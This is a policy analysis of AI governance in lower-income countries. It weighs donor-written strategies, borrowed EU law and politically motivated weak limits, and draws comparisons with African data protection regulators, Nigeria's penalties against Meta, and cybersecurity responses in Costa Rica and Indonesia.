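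The plant's history supports them only in part. Ferdinand Marcos's government began building it in 1976, near a volcano. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, an official inquiry found thousands of defects, and the contract drew allegations of corruption. The plant was almost ready to run when Marcos fell from power in February 1986. The Chernobyl disaster followed two months later, and the new government shelved the project, though Filipinos went on paying for it until 2007.

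A proper safety review before construction of the Bataan plant might have saved most of the money, which is a good reason to check early. But corruption, a revolution and a disaster in another country also helped end the project. The country then suffered severe power cuts in the early 1990s, so abandoning the plant did harm too. An official who dislikes regulation could cite Bataan as a case where safety objections destroyed a finished investment.

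M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, is an even less straightforward example. Wiaterek and colleagues credit its success to institutional backing and strong security. Security surely helped, but Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 without a law designed for it, and parliament didn't pass a payments act until 2011. The central bank did require customers' money to be held in a trust account, separate from the phone company's own funds. M-PESA is therefore evidence for starting with one or two well-chosen safeguards and adding fuller rules later, not for needing a complete regulatory system before adopting a technology.

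India is their example of building safety into digital public infrastructure from the outset. The safeguards it has promoted internationally are real, but much of the protection in India also came after adoption. Its digital identity system had enrolled more than a billion people years before the country passed a general data protection law.

Their evidence on the cost of neglect is mixed. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attack is a strong argument for spending on cybersecurity, but it did not depend on AI. They also write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or US$4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two numbers cannot both be right, because Africa's GDP was well over US$2 trillion and US$4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of that.

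Wiaterek and colleagues write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, a lack of trust is probably not holding adoption back, and safety rules will not speed it up much in the short run by building trust. But the rules could still prevent a scandal that destroys that trust later.

The cases show that some safeguards are cheap and some failures very damaging, but they don't rule out a trade-off between safety and growth. Wiaterek and colleagues picked cases that fit their argument, and a fair test would also include countries where safety rules slowed a useful technology. The Kenyan licensing bill might have had that effect. Whether safety and growth conflict seems to depend on the rule, and even a good rule takes up the time of officials, who are in short supply.

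### Help with writing the rules

Foreign organisations have supplied much of the text on ethics and governance in African governments' AI policies. Germany's GIZ did so mainly through FAIR Forward, a programme that ran from 2019 to 2026. Dubey, Salvi and colleagues report in *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) that the programme supported national AI strategies in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda and developed ethical guidelines for buying AI, protecting data and holding the users of algorithms to account.

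In Rwanda, the government and GIZ brought in The Future Society, a nonprofit, to help with the AI policy, ethical guidelines and an implementation plan, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020). Kenya's project started with a meeting of about 70 people in April 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*. In Ghana, GIZ also supported a guide for AI practitioners and trained members of parliament and the Data Protection Commission, according to GIZ's *Replication part (5)* (2026). BMZ's *FAIR Forward* (2022) describes how the programme also helped the Smart Africa alliance write its continental blueprint. These texts may resemble each other partly because the same donor was involved in so many of them.

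Chowdhury and Das write that Bangladesh also worked with GIZ, but Bangladesh is not one of FAIR Forward's seven partner countries (Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda), so GIZ may have helped in some other way. UNESCO's influence is easier to trace, since UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) builds on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Bangladeshis still did much of the drafting. SOAS, a university in London, reports that its doctoral scholar Nazam Laila co-drafted the policy with national experts.

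Outside help may have led some strategies to give safety more weight than the governments behind them do. Ghana and Rwanda, which both had GIZ's support, scored higher on safety in their strategies than in their leaders' speeches. But Nigeria and Ethiopia, which were not partners in the GIZ programme, show the same gap, so this is weak evidence.

GIZ, too, works on more than governance. Of the eleven actions it lists for Ghana, three concern national policy or training for lawmakers and regulators. Most of the others involve farming, research and technical skills.

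Dubey and colleagues state that over 165 million people "benefit from improved governance frameworks". That figure must include whole populations, and the new AI bodies in Ghana and Kenya do not yet exist. The programme ended in 2026, the year Ghana's Cabinet approved its strategy, so any further help will have to come from another programme.

### Money for adoption from Google and the Gates Foundation

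Just Security describes Google's US$2.1 million commitment as support for implementing Nigeria's AI strategy. Chowdhury and Das cite Just Security but write that the money was for developing the strategy. Google's announcement, Balogun's *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, shows that the company's charitable arm gave the money to five organisations. Three teach AI skills or run an innovation contest, and the other two teach young people about online safety and strengthen the cyber defences of public institutions.

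This money also could not have paid for the drafting. Nigeria launched its strategy in April 2025 and issued the final text that September. Google announced the grant on 28 November, according to Oluka (2025).

The draft strategy itself contains better evidence of Google's influence. It summarises a Google report called "AI Sprinters", which recommends that developing countries adopt cloud-first policies everywhere, train people in AI, modernise their data systems and support "AI-enabling regulation". The draft then states that these points guide Nigeria's strategy. Google sells cloud services, so it has an interest in the first recommendation.

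The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), lists 151 contributors. About 22 worked for five foreign technology companies: seven for Huawei, five each for Meta and Microsoft, three for Amazon and two for Google. Many more were university researchers. The list does not show whose advice the government took. It is normal for governments to consult companies that will have to follow the rules, but it becomes a problem when officials lack the expertise to challenge what the companies tell them.

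Nigeria's strategy nevertheless has one of Africa's strongest treatments of risk. According to Digital Policy Alert, it refers to UNESCO's recommendation, the American risk management framework and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Google's involvement evidently did not keep safety out of the text, but it could still affect which parts of the strategy the government carries out first.

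The Gates Foundation's money is more clearly for adoption. Its grant record for Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), lists US$7,374,838 over 34 months, close to the original promise. The grant is meant to spread AI tools for maternal health, farming and learning, with "ethical governance" as one of the means.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
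| Google.org | Five organisations in Nigeria | US$2.1 million | AI skills, online safety, cyber defence |
| Gates Foundation | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Rwanda | US$7.4 million | AI for health, farming and education |
| Gates Foundation | eFiche, Rwanda | US$2.2 million | AI in primary health care |
| Gates Foundation | Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute | US$350,000 | AI in health, farming and public services |
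| Gates Foundation | AI Scaling Hub, Nigeria | US$7.5 million | Developing and deploying AI |

The eFiche and Ethiopian rows come from the Gates Foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025) and *Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2025), and ITWeb Africa reported on the Nigerian hub. None of the five focuses mainly on an AI regulator.

The two Rwandan grants in the table total US$9.6 million, well short of the US$17.5 million the government has reported for the hub. The rest may come from other grants or from money the foundation has promised but not yet awarded.

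These grants probably did not divert money from oversight, since a global health foundation would be unlikely to fund a regulator instead, but they can still take up people's time. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution helped write Rwanda's AI policy and now hosts the Scaling Hub, where its staff have a large grant, a deadline and five adoption projects to deliver. The hub is also supposed to advise on regulation, which could include rules for its own projects.

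Some outside funders support both AI governance and AI adoption. GIZ funds farming tools as well as policy, and some of Google's money pays for digital safety. But outside help for governance has mostly produced documents and training, while help for adoption pays for working products.

### Why governments copy European law

A government drafting an AI law can save a lot of work by starting from the EU's AI Act. The text is public, lawyers have already argued over its definitions, and foreign investors recognise its terms. Exporters may have to follow European rules anyway, which is part of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect", the EU's ability to spread its rules through the size of its market. Poorer countries have also produced few alternatives. Of more than 470 sets of AI principles published between 2011 and 2023, only 2% came from Africa and 5% from Latin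 America and the Caribbean, according to the T20 Brasil brief.

It is easy to overstate how much governments copy from each other. Chowdhury and Das think Bangladesh's AI policy reads like an EU document, but the draft cited frameworks from the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to The Financial Express' *Draft AI policy tightens state oversight*. Many of these frameworks share ideas with the EU's law, so similar text does not prove that Bangladesh borrowed directly from it.

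A borrowed law depends on the same kinds of institutions as the original. Suppose that Bangladesh adopted the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems and a bank in Dhaka bought credit-scoring software from a foreign company. The company would first have to show that the software met the law's requirements, which is much easier if technical standards exist. It would then register the product in a public database that somebody would have to run. Inspectors would need the skill to check the company's documents and the power to demand more. If they found a fault, they could threaten to ban the product, but a large supplier might leave a small market. A court would have to hear any appeal quickly enough for the ruling to matter.

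Europe can rely on product inspectors, established courts and data protection rules that have applied since 2018, while Bangladesh would have to build several of these at once. A copied law also does not change when the original does. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so a country that copied the original timetable could now find its own rules in force before Europe's.

Copying can still be sensible. A parliament might adopt the EU's list of banned practices and its duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but leave out the system of technical assessments. The bans and the disclosure duty need fewer specialists, although somebody still has to enforce them.

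### Governments that gain from weak limits

Rules that apply to the government itself offer the best chance of telling whether it lacks capacity or will. A ministry may be unable to test a foreign company's model, but it can decide what its own police are allowed to do.

| Missing safeguard | What it needs | Likelier reason for its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of closed frontier models | Rare specialists and the developer's cooperation | Capacity |
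| Audits of banks' credit-scoring systems | A small expert team and legal powers | Mostly capacity |
| A public list of AI systems that ministries use | A cabinet order and some clerical work | Mixed |
| A court order before police use facial recognition | A short law and working courts | Mostly will |

Uganda, another lower-income country, shows why a government might prefer weak limits. Its police bought a camera network with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for about US$126 million. After deadly protests over the arrest of an opposition presidential candidate in November 2020, the police said they had used the cameras to track down suspects. A state that can buy and run such a network has the capacity to write rules for it, but those rules would restrict a tool that helps the government against its opponents.

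Security is sometimes a genuine reason for surveillance. Uganda and Kenya have suffered terrorist attacks, and cameras can help solve ordinary crimes. That may justify buying the cameras, but it does not explain why judges should have no say in how police use them. Wealthy democracies also resist limits on their security services, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. A government that copies this exemption but lacks courts and a press like Europe's may remove the most important limit in the law.

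Governments that don't want to restrain themselves may still want to regulate everyone else. LaForge warns that monitoring bodies with invasive reporting powers could create human rights risks in some countries. An AI regulator controlled by a minister could demand data from a newspaper or an opposition party's software supplier while leaving the police alone. More staff and money would make such a regulator more dangerous, so donors who want to build capacity should first check whether the law also binds the state.

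Most cases are less clear than police surveillance. Bangladesh wrote an AI strategy with detailed roadmaps in 2019–20 and carried out almost none of them. Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* attributes this more to the absence of binding commitments than to political upheaval, while Chowdhury and Das blame the structure of the bureaucracy. Both explanations could be right, because a government that expects to lack staff has good reason to avoid binding commitments, and without them the finance ministry has little reason to pay for staff.

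## Data protection as a comparison

Data protection laws give people rights over information about them, and most create a data protection authority to enforce those rights. African governments were short of specialists and money when they passed these laws, as they are now with AI. Many still set up a regulator, so their experience can be used to check how much a lack of capacity limits what governments can do.

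### Counting laws and regulators

Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001. By May 2022, 33 African countries had one, according to *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent* (King'ori and Dorwart, 2022). In April 2026, *Data Governance Across Africa*, an online map by Strathmore University's law centre, CIPIT, showed 44 countries with a law and 37 data protection authorities in operation.

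The text beside the map also says that seven countries have no general law and a further 17 lack a fully working authority. But the map covers 54 countries and 44 have a law, so ten should have none. The figures are probably mislabelled. Seven matches the number of countries with a law but no working authority (44 minus 37), and 17 matches the total with no working authority (54 minus 37).

Other counts differ partly because of their dates and partly because of what they include. Kimumwe counts 40 laws. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) gives about 45, including Burundi's, which the National Assembly adopted that January. A stricter count would exclude that law until the president signed it or it took effect. Researchers also have to decide whether to count data protection rules that are part of a broader statute, such as the Democratic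 Republic of Congo's Digital Code.

It is even harder to agree on which authorities are operating. Tech Hive Advisory refers to Mozambique's data protection authority but also lists Mozambique among the countries that might soon pass a data protection law. A regulator may also have a chair and a website for years before it opens its first investigation.

### From law to regulator

The time between passing a law and setting up an authority varies enormously.

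| Country | Law | Authority | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (low-income) | 2021 | 2022 | The existing cybersecurity authority took on the work |
| Kenya (lower-middle) | 2019 | 2020 | More than 110 decisions in 2025 |
| Philippines (lower-middle at the time) | 2012 | 2016 | Orders against lenders and a biometrics company |
| Angola (lower-middle) | 2011 | 2016, by decree | Fines of US$505,000 and US$112,000 in mid-2026 |
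| Republic of Congo (lower-middle) | 2019 | 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Cape Verde (now upper-middle) | 2001 | 2015 | 1,307 authorisations but no published fines by 2022 |
| Lesotho (lower-middle) | 2011 | None by March 2026 | None |
| Nicaragua (lower-middle) | 2012 | None on record | None |

King'ori and Dorwart give the dates for Angola and Cape Verde, and Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports Angola's fines. Lesotho's government had still not appointed its commission when Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* came out in March 2026.

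King'ori and Dorwart attribute such delays to political obstacles, competing priorities, and shortages of money and expertise. National income does not explain the order of countries in the table. Rwanda is in a lower income group than Lesotho but had a working office within about a year, largely because it gave the job to an existing body. Lesotho has only about two million people and a small civil service, but so do several island states that have set up a regulator. Over 14 years, a Lesotho government could very probably have appointed a few commissioners if it had wanted to.

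The Philippines and Nicaragua are a useful comparison because both passed data protection laws in 2012, when both were lower-middle-income countries. The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry that handles personal data for foreign companies, and its legislators wanted to reassure those clients. Even so, the National Privacy Commission did not start work until March 2016. Within weeks, hackers published the records of about 55 million voters. The new commission investigated and recommended prosecuting the head of the election commission, showing early on that it would take on powerful people. In 2019 it ordered 26 online lending apps to stop using borrowers' data, after complaints that lenders were shaming people in front of their friends and employers.

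Nicaragua's data protection law gave enforcement to a new directorate in the finance ministry, but more than a decade later legal guides still reported that the directorate did not exist. The government did find the capacity to police the internet in other ways, passing a cybercrime law in 2020 that prosecutors used against critics. Two countries are too few to generalise from, but in Nicaragua a lack of political interest explains the missing directorate better than a lack of officials does.

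### Kenya's underfunded but busy regulator

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had ten staff in 2021, although the Public Service Commission had approved 92 posts, 57 of them technical. In its plan for 2022 to 2025, the office projected a resource gap of 76%, meaning it expected to have only about a quarter of the budget it thought it needed.

The office nevertheless issued more than 110 decisions in 2025, or about two a week. This can be reconciled with the gap, which the office measured against its own plan. A new regulator has every reason to plan ambitiously, and the office has probably hired people since 2021. Many of its decisions also concern fairly simple complaints. In recent cases, a school published a child's exam results in a national newspaper without the parents' consent, and a health-care provider used a former employee's data for commercial purposes. The second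 case cost the provider KSh 500,000, or about US$3,900.

Kenya's experience is therefore good evidence that a poorly funded office can run a complaints service, but weaker evidence that it could audit a bank's credit-scoring model, which takes different skills and far more time per case.

King'ori and Dorwart found in 2022 that African data protection regulators mainly registered organisations and authorised data transfers, perhaps because formal investigations are expensive. Tunisia (lower-middle-income) was an exception, with 117 fines in 2020. Even the authority in South Africa (upper-middle-income), one of the best-resourced on the continent, has reported funding shortfalls and trouble keeping skilled staff, according to Cenfri.

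### How Niger closed its authority

A government can also build a regulator and later abolish it. On 8 June 2026 the military government of Niger, a low-income country, closed nine public bodies by decree, including its data protection authority and its water and transport regulators. According to Bénin Web TV's *Niger* (2026), the decree dismissed the heads of all nine, sent seconded civil servants back to their ministries, ended the contracts of other staff and transferred the bodies' property to the finance ministry. The justice and interior ministries took over the data protection authority's functions.

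Supporters describe this as sound management of public money. An opinion piece, Tamtaminfo's *Analyse du décret n°2026-310* (2026), argues that the nine bodies duplicated the work of ministries and that closing them could save 8 to 12 billion CFA francs a year for security, schools and health care. That would be roughly US$2 million a year for each body. The savings figure is the writer's estimate and does not come from published accounts, but the argument is reasonable in a country with an insurgency and too few classrooms.

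Money may well explain the closure of the transport regulator. The data authority's closure is harder to explain this way because part of its job was to restrain the state. Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026) describes a national terrorism database, created in 2024, with overbroad criteria for inclusion and few ways to challenge an entry. The government has used the order that created the database to provisionally strip 25 people of their nationality, including several exiled opponents. The interior ministry, which is responsible for public security, now also helps to protect citizens' data from misuse by the state. The closure and the database may be unconnected, but the government had an obvious interest in not having an independent data authority.

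### The Malabo Convention

Niger also seems to have broken the African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which obliges each member to have an independent data protection authority. The convention, adopted in Malabo in June 2014, also covers electronic commerce and cybercrime. Niger was one of the 15 states whose ratifications brought it into force.

Those 15 ratifications took almost nine years. Senegal ratified in 2016, and others followed at about two a year. Mauritania (lower-middle-income) supplied the fifteenth in May 2023. The convention's terms set a 30-day wait after the AU received that ratification, so it came into force on 8 June. Niger closed its data protection authority three years later, on 8 June 2026.

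At least 24 countries have passed a national law without ratifying the convention, based on Kimumwe's figures of 40 national laws and 16 ratifications. One reason may be that a national law can reassure foreign businesses and bring in fees, while ratification adds obligations to other African states and has few immediate rewards. The convention's breadth probably also made ratification harder, since the ministries responsible for trade, justice and communications all had a stake in it.

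A continental AI treaty could easily take as long to ratify as the Malabo Convention did, and have as little effect on governments that later change their minds. The convention's text may still have been a useful model for national drafters, whether or not it was in force.

### Nigeria's cases against Meta

Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, has gone further than any other African state in challenging a large technology company. Three separate agencies imposed penalties on Meta, and a group of private applicants brought a fourth case against it, though news reports often conflate these cases.

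| Who acted | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), July 2024 | US$220 million | Tribunal upheld it in April 2025; settlement talks in September 2026 |
| Advertising Regulatory Council (ARCON), October 2024 | ₦60 billion, about US$37 million | Court annulled it in June 2026 |
| Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), February 2025 | US$32.8 million | Settled in October 2025; orders set aside |
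| Six private applicants, September 2026 | US$100,000 in damages | Meta has appealed |

The consumer and competition agency (FCCPC), rather than the data protection authority, imposed the largest penalty, although the two investigated together for 38 months. The FCCPC objected that WhatsApp users had to accept new privacy terms or stop using the service, and that Nigerians had less control over their data than users elsewhere. A tribunal upheld nearly all of the agency's findings, according to the FCCPC's *Violations* (2025), though it struck out one of the agency's orders.

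It is unclear whether Nigeria has collected any money from winning the case. Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) found no confirmation of payment two months after the June 2025 deadline. More than a year later, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

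Nigeria's data protection commission settled its case against Meta on much weaker terms than it had first imposed. After a 17-month investigation, the commission had issued a fine and eight corrective orders, and Meta went to court to overturn both. Premium Times' *Inside Nigeria's deal to write off $32.8 million fine against Meta* (2026), based on certified copies of the settlement, reports that the commission set aside its orders and released Meta from all related claims, while Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay the commission's lawyers. An order to obtain specific consent for targeted advertising became a promise of "best endeavours" and a restatement of existing legal requirements.

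The commission denies that it wrote off the fine. Its spokesperson said the settlement reduced the amount, with part of the money going to the government and joint projects with Meta replacing the rest (TheNigeriaLawyer, 2026). The commission has not disclosed how much the government received. Premium Times reports no such payment in the settlement terms, so either there is another document or one of the accounts is wrong. This undisclosed sum appears to be the only money that any of the three agencies has reported receiving, out of about US$290 million in penalties.

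The settlement led to a two-year programme, launched in June 2026, in which Meta supports public awareness campaigns and the training of data protection officers. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the commission insists that it keeps all its powers. The programme may do some good, but a regulator short of resources now runs projects with help from a company it has to supervise.

In the private case, a Lagos judge ruled that accepting Meta's general terms did not give the company a lawful basis for profiling users for advertising. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge awarded the applicants US$100,000 of the US$200 million they had sought. The judge also gave Meta eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the law. Legal 500's *Lagos State High Court Awards Usd 100,000 In Damages Against Meta*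 (2026) confirms that the company has appealed. Private suits of this kind use court time without requiring work from the regulator. The six applicants obtained their finding in just over eight months, on the same practice that the commission had agreed not to pursue further.

### Why the consumer agency did best

Market size helped the FCCPC. The data protection commission said Meta's practices had affected more than 60 million Nigerians. Dawn reported in May 2025 that Meta had warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. The services stayed, presumably because the company had more to lose by leaving than by staying to argue its case. Lesotho, with its much smaller market, could not count on the same outcome.

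The agency also asked for a safeguard that Meta already knew how to provide. Its acting head at the time, Adamu Abdullahi, said that users in other countries could choose whether to share their data and Nigerians could not, according to Quick News Africa's *$200m fine on Meta, WhatsApp, based on discriminatory practices*. The agency ordered Meta to show users a screen where they could agree or refuse to share additional data, and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) considered this order at least as significant as the fine. The US$220 million fine was only about half a day's revenue for Meta in 2024. A regulator that demands an existing safeguard doesn't have to design one or prove that it is technically possible, and a small AI regulator could use the same approach with a company that offers stronger protections in Europe.

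The agency also benefited from older and broader legal powers. Competition law let it treat a privacy violation as an abuse of a dominant position, and the tribunal confirmed that the agency could act on data protection even though another regulator also covered the subject.

Careful procedure was the main difference between the FCCPC's win against Meta and the loss by ARCON, the advertising regulator. The tribunal found that the FCCPC had given Meta ample opportunity to respond, whereas ARCON made its accusation and demanded ₦60 billion in the same notice. According to TVC News' *Lagos Court Nullifies ARCON's N60Bn Fine On Facebook Nigeria* (2026), the judge ruled that this denied the company a fair hearing and that only a court could impose such a penalty. ARCON had also pursued Meta's Nigerian subsidiary without proving that it controlled Facebook or Instagram. The FCCPC's approach took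 more than three years and a strong legal team, which many smaller administrations could not spare for one company.

Even a well-run case depends on the rest of the government staying interested. Business Day's *Big Tech's invisible hand in Nigeria* (2026) traced at least 17 meetings, projects and partnerships between large technology companies and Nigerian public bodies since 2024. In February 2025, the data protection commission met Meta, Microsoft and Google to discuss working together, then fined Meta within days of reports about the meeting. In May 2026, another part of the government launched a public-service assistant built with Meta's technology. A state that wants a company's AI products has a reason to avoid a long dispute with it, though none of this proves that the partnerships softened the settlement. The agencies did not answer the newspaper's questions about timing.

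Nigeria has therefore shown that a lower-income state can investigate a very large company and win in court, but not yet that it can collect the money or make the company change its service.

### Why data protection rose up the agenda

Trade gave governments a practical reason to pass data protection laws. The EU restricts transfers of personal data outside its borders, but the European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision", which allows data to flow freely to a country whose protections it considers essentially equivalent to Europe's. An independent regulator counts in a country's favour, so governments have a reason to set one up as well as pass a law. Kenya's talks with the EU had reached their final stages by mid-2026, and it would be the first African country to receive such a decision. Colombia (upper-middle-income) has also proposed recognising Kenya and South Africa. A protocol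 to Africa's continental free trade agreement now also requires members to have a general data protection law.

AI safety has little of this support. The EU's AI Act binds exporters but offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so having a good AI regulator in Kenya would not give a Kenyan start-up easier access to Europe. This is probably the most important difference between the two fields, because it leaves AI safety without the argument most likely to persuade a finance or trade minister.

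Data protection violations also have victims who can recognise what happened to them. Borrowers in several countries found that lending apps had contacted people in their phone contacts about their debts. In Nigeria, an earlier regulator fined one digital lender 10 million naira. In Kenya, eleven subscribers won KSh 9.9 million in damages from the telephone company Safaricom over privacy violations. Victims of some AI deployment risks can also recognise the harm, such as a known person who appears in a deepfake. But someone refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision, and the future victims of a dangerous model cannot file a complaint now.

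A ready legal model saved governments much of the drafting. Cenfri dates African countries' copying of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to 2016, the year the EU adopted it. The laws in Cape Verde, Angola and Lesotho are older, but their drafters could draw on earlier European law. Officials adopting a data protection act could see how courts and regulators had applied similar rules for decades. AI safety has a model in the EU's AI Act, but nobody yet has comparable experience of enforcing it.

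Registration fees made data regulators easier to fund. Almost every employer, school, clinic and shop with a customer list holds personal data, so a regulator can charge very many organisations a small fee each. Ghana's authority introduced size-based fees in February 2026, and Tanzania (lower-middle-income) set a registration deadline for April that year. An AI regulator would have fewer organisations to charge and would first have to find out which organisations use AI.

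Fees have a drawback that would also affect an AI regulator. An office that depends on registration fees has a reason to keep registering people when it could be investigating them, and King'ori and Dorwart report concerns that relying on such income could keep authorities from doing their full job. Kimumwe adds that many African oversight bodies lack financial independence and answer to political appointees instead of parliament. A regulator with its own income is harder to defund, though Niger's example shows that a government can still close it.

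AI safety resembles data protection in having some identifiable victims and a possible source of fees, but its legal model is less mature and it offers almost none of the trade benefits. This suggests that governments would give AI safety less attention than data protection even if both needed the same number of officials.

### What data regulators can do about AI

Sidney argues that African states already regulate some AI through data protection law. If a lender in Nairobi uses software to score loan applicants, the regulator can ask what information the software uses, where the lender obtained it and whether applicants know. It can require the lender to assess the risks in advance and to let rejected applicants request human review. If the lender had no right to the data, the regulator can order it to stop.

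The Worldcoin case shows that regulators can use these powers to real effect without an AI law. Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scanned people's irises in many countries to give them digital proof that they were human. A Kenyan court found its collection of biometric data unlawful, and in early 2026 the country's data protection authority confirmed that the company had deleted the data it had gathered from Kenyans. The Philippine commission ordered the project to stop in October 2025.

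A Kenyan court also suspended an AI-assisted service for reading medical scans in 2026, over alleged breaches of data protection law and two sets of health rules. In February, the heads of data protection authorities in 61 countries, including Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, called for safeguards against realistic AI-generated images of people who had not consented. The statement required very little of the smaller authorities and gave them a joint position on products that none of them could test alone.

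Nigeria's commission tried to go further in 2025, when it ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and the country's democratic development. This is close to what an AI regulator might ask. The settlement reduced the order to a general promise to meet the law's requirements on impact assessments. The commission could make such a demand under its existing law, but it gave the demand up before a court could test whether it was enforceable.

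Other harms fall outside data protection altogether. The law lets a regulator ask whether a company may use someone's information, but a system can use that information lawfully and still be dangerous. The scan-reading service could have every patient's consent and still miss tuberculosis in people unlike those in its training data. A chatbot that gives a farmer the wrong pesticide dose may use no personal data at all. Personal data may also play no part when a model helps criminals attack a power grid, or when a country depends on one foreign supplier.

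State surveillance, such as Uganda's police cameras, involves large amounts of personal data, so in principle it falls under the data regulator's authority. But many laws make exceptions for national security, and the regulator may depend on the same government for its budget.

Some countries may extend their data protection regulators' remit to cover AI. Nigeria's Senate has begun reviewing the country's data protection act to deal with new technology, and the data protection commission is considering amendments on AI, robotics and big data. An amendment could extend the commission's powers but would not provide it with engineers who can test AI models.

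## Cybersecurity, telecoms and digital identity as comparisons

Poorer governments have built public bodies in several other technical fields where specialists were scarce. Cybersecurity is the closest to AI safety, since both involve paying to prevent failures that may never happen. It also offers a way to test the common prediction that governments will take AI safety seriously after the first disaster. Telecoms and digital identity show what can lead governments to prioritise a field without a disaster.

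### Costa Rica after the 2022 ransomware attacks

Costa Rica was upper-middle-income in 2022 and has been high-income since July 2025, so it is only a comparison here. In April and May 2022, two criminal groups, Conti and Hive, attacked its finance ministry, social security fund and other public bodies with ransomware. President Rodrigo Chaves took office during the crisis, and his government's first decree declared a national emergency. Chaves called the attacks a wake-up call after "decades of negligence", according to The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*.

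A government survey that June found that 188 of 226 public institutions had no cybersecurity specialists and 86 did not test whether they could restore their backups, QCostaRica reported. The government spent US$25 million trying to recover the data but permanently lost some patients' clinical records, according to QCostaRica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*.

The emergency brought in tools and temporary staff much faster than permanent jobs. *Informe Final de Gestión* (Brenes Ramírez, 2023), an exit report by the country's director of digital governance, describes a national response team with three regular posts, one of them vacant. The team's coordinator had resigned in July 2022, and the ministry could not refill the post because it belonged to the telecommunications branch. By August, the authorities had also rejected a request for new posts in the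 directorate. Emergency funds eventually paid for nine more people for one year, which brought the team to twelve and allowed it to work around the clock.

Even emergency funding was slow. The national emergency commission approved a response plan in July but did not approve the investment plans until October, about six months after the first attack. The state auditor then ordered the ministry to work out how the team would continue as an ordinary public service once the emergency ended.

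The budget of the ministry responsible, MICITT, rose later still. It was about 6.4 to 7.3 billion colones a year from 2020 to 2022, according to MICITT's budget documents. MICITT reported that it spent 6.2 billion in 2023, the first full year after the attacks, but had 10.8 billion available in 2024 and 10.2 billion in 2025. These figures also cover science and telecoms, so they do not show how much of the increase went to cybersecurity.

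Foreign money arrived sooner, with the United States promising Costa Rica US$25 million in March 2023, partly for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks (The White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*, 2023). The minister, Paula Bogantes, acknowledged that cybersecurity had not previously received enough attention as a national priority (The Tico Times, *US Donates $25M to Boost Costa Rica's Cybersecurity*, 2023).

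NCSI's *Costa Rica* records that the country now has a strategy for 2023 to 2027 and a cybersecurity directorate with a response team and an operations centre. The crisis therefore led to lasting institutions, although they developed unevenly. The state auditor, Contraloría General (2023), found that the health ministry had adopted security rules after it was itself attacked in September 2022 but had no training plan for its security staff. MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026* still lists cybersecurity, stable funding and specialist staff among the challenges for the next government.

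### Indonesia after the 2024 attack on its data centre

Indonesia was also upper-middle-income when hackers attacked its temporary national data centre in Surabaya on 20 June 2024. The attack disrupted 282 public services, including immigration and online school registration, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack*. TechRadar's *Indonesia president orders audit of government data centers* reported that one of the two affected centres had no backup for 98% of its data.

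The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, told parliament that backup capacity was available but optional, and that agencies had gone without it because of tight budgets. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission, called this "stupidity", according to a press report republished by APSN (2024). The minister was right that budgets were tight, but Hafid's criticism was also fair, because the government had chosen to make backups optional and could have changed that at no cost.

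Indonesia's national cyber agency, BSSN, has received much more money since then. The table uses figures from the budget office of the country's parliament, the DPR.

| Year | BSSN budget (Rp billion) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,022 | Spent |
| 2023 | 599 | Spent |
| 2024 (attack in June) | 884 | Spent |
| 2025 | 1,066 | Expected |
| 2026 | 2,996 | Draft ceiling |

Spending rose by 48% in the year of the attack, and the draft ceiling for 2026, about US$180 million, is five times what the agency spent in 2023. The attack probably does not explain all of this increase. *Analisis Pagu Indikatif Badan Siber dan Sandi Negara* (Sirait, Aida and Iskandar, 2025) puts the agency's allocation at Rp 624 billion for 2023 and Rp 778 billion for 2024, so some of the increase may have been planned before June. The 2026 money includes foreign loans and may not all be spent. In 2020 the agency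 spent less than half of its Rp 2,206 billion allocation.

Parliament gave the agency Rp 1,322 billion for 2025, but government-wide savings cut the expected total by about a fifth only months after the attack. In September 2024, the government had found just Rp 27 billion, or 5.6%, of the Rp 486 billion that the data centre needed for 2025, according to another report republished by APSN (2024).

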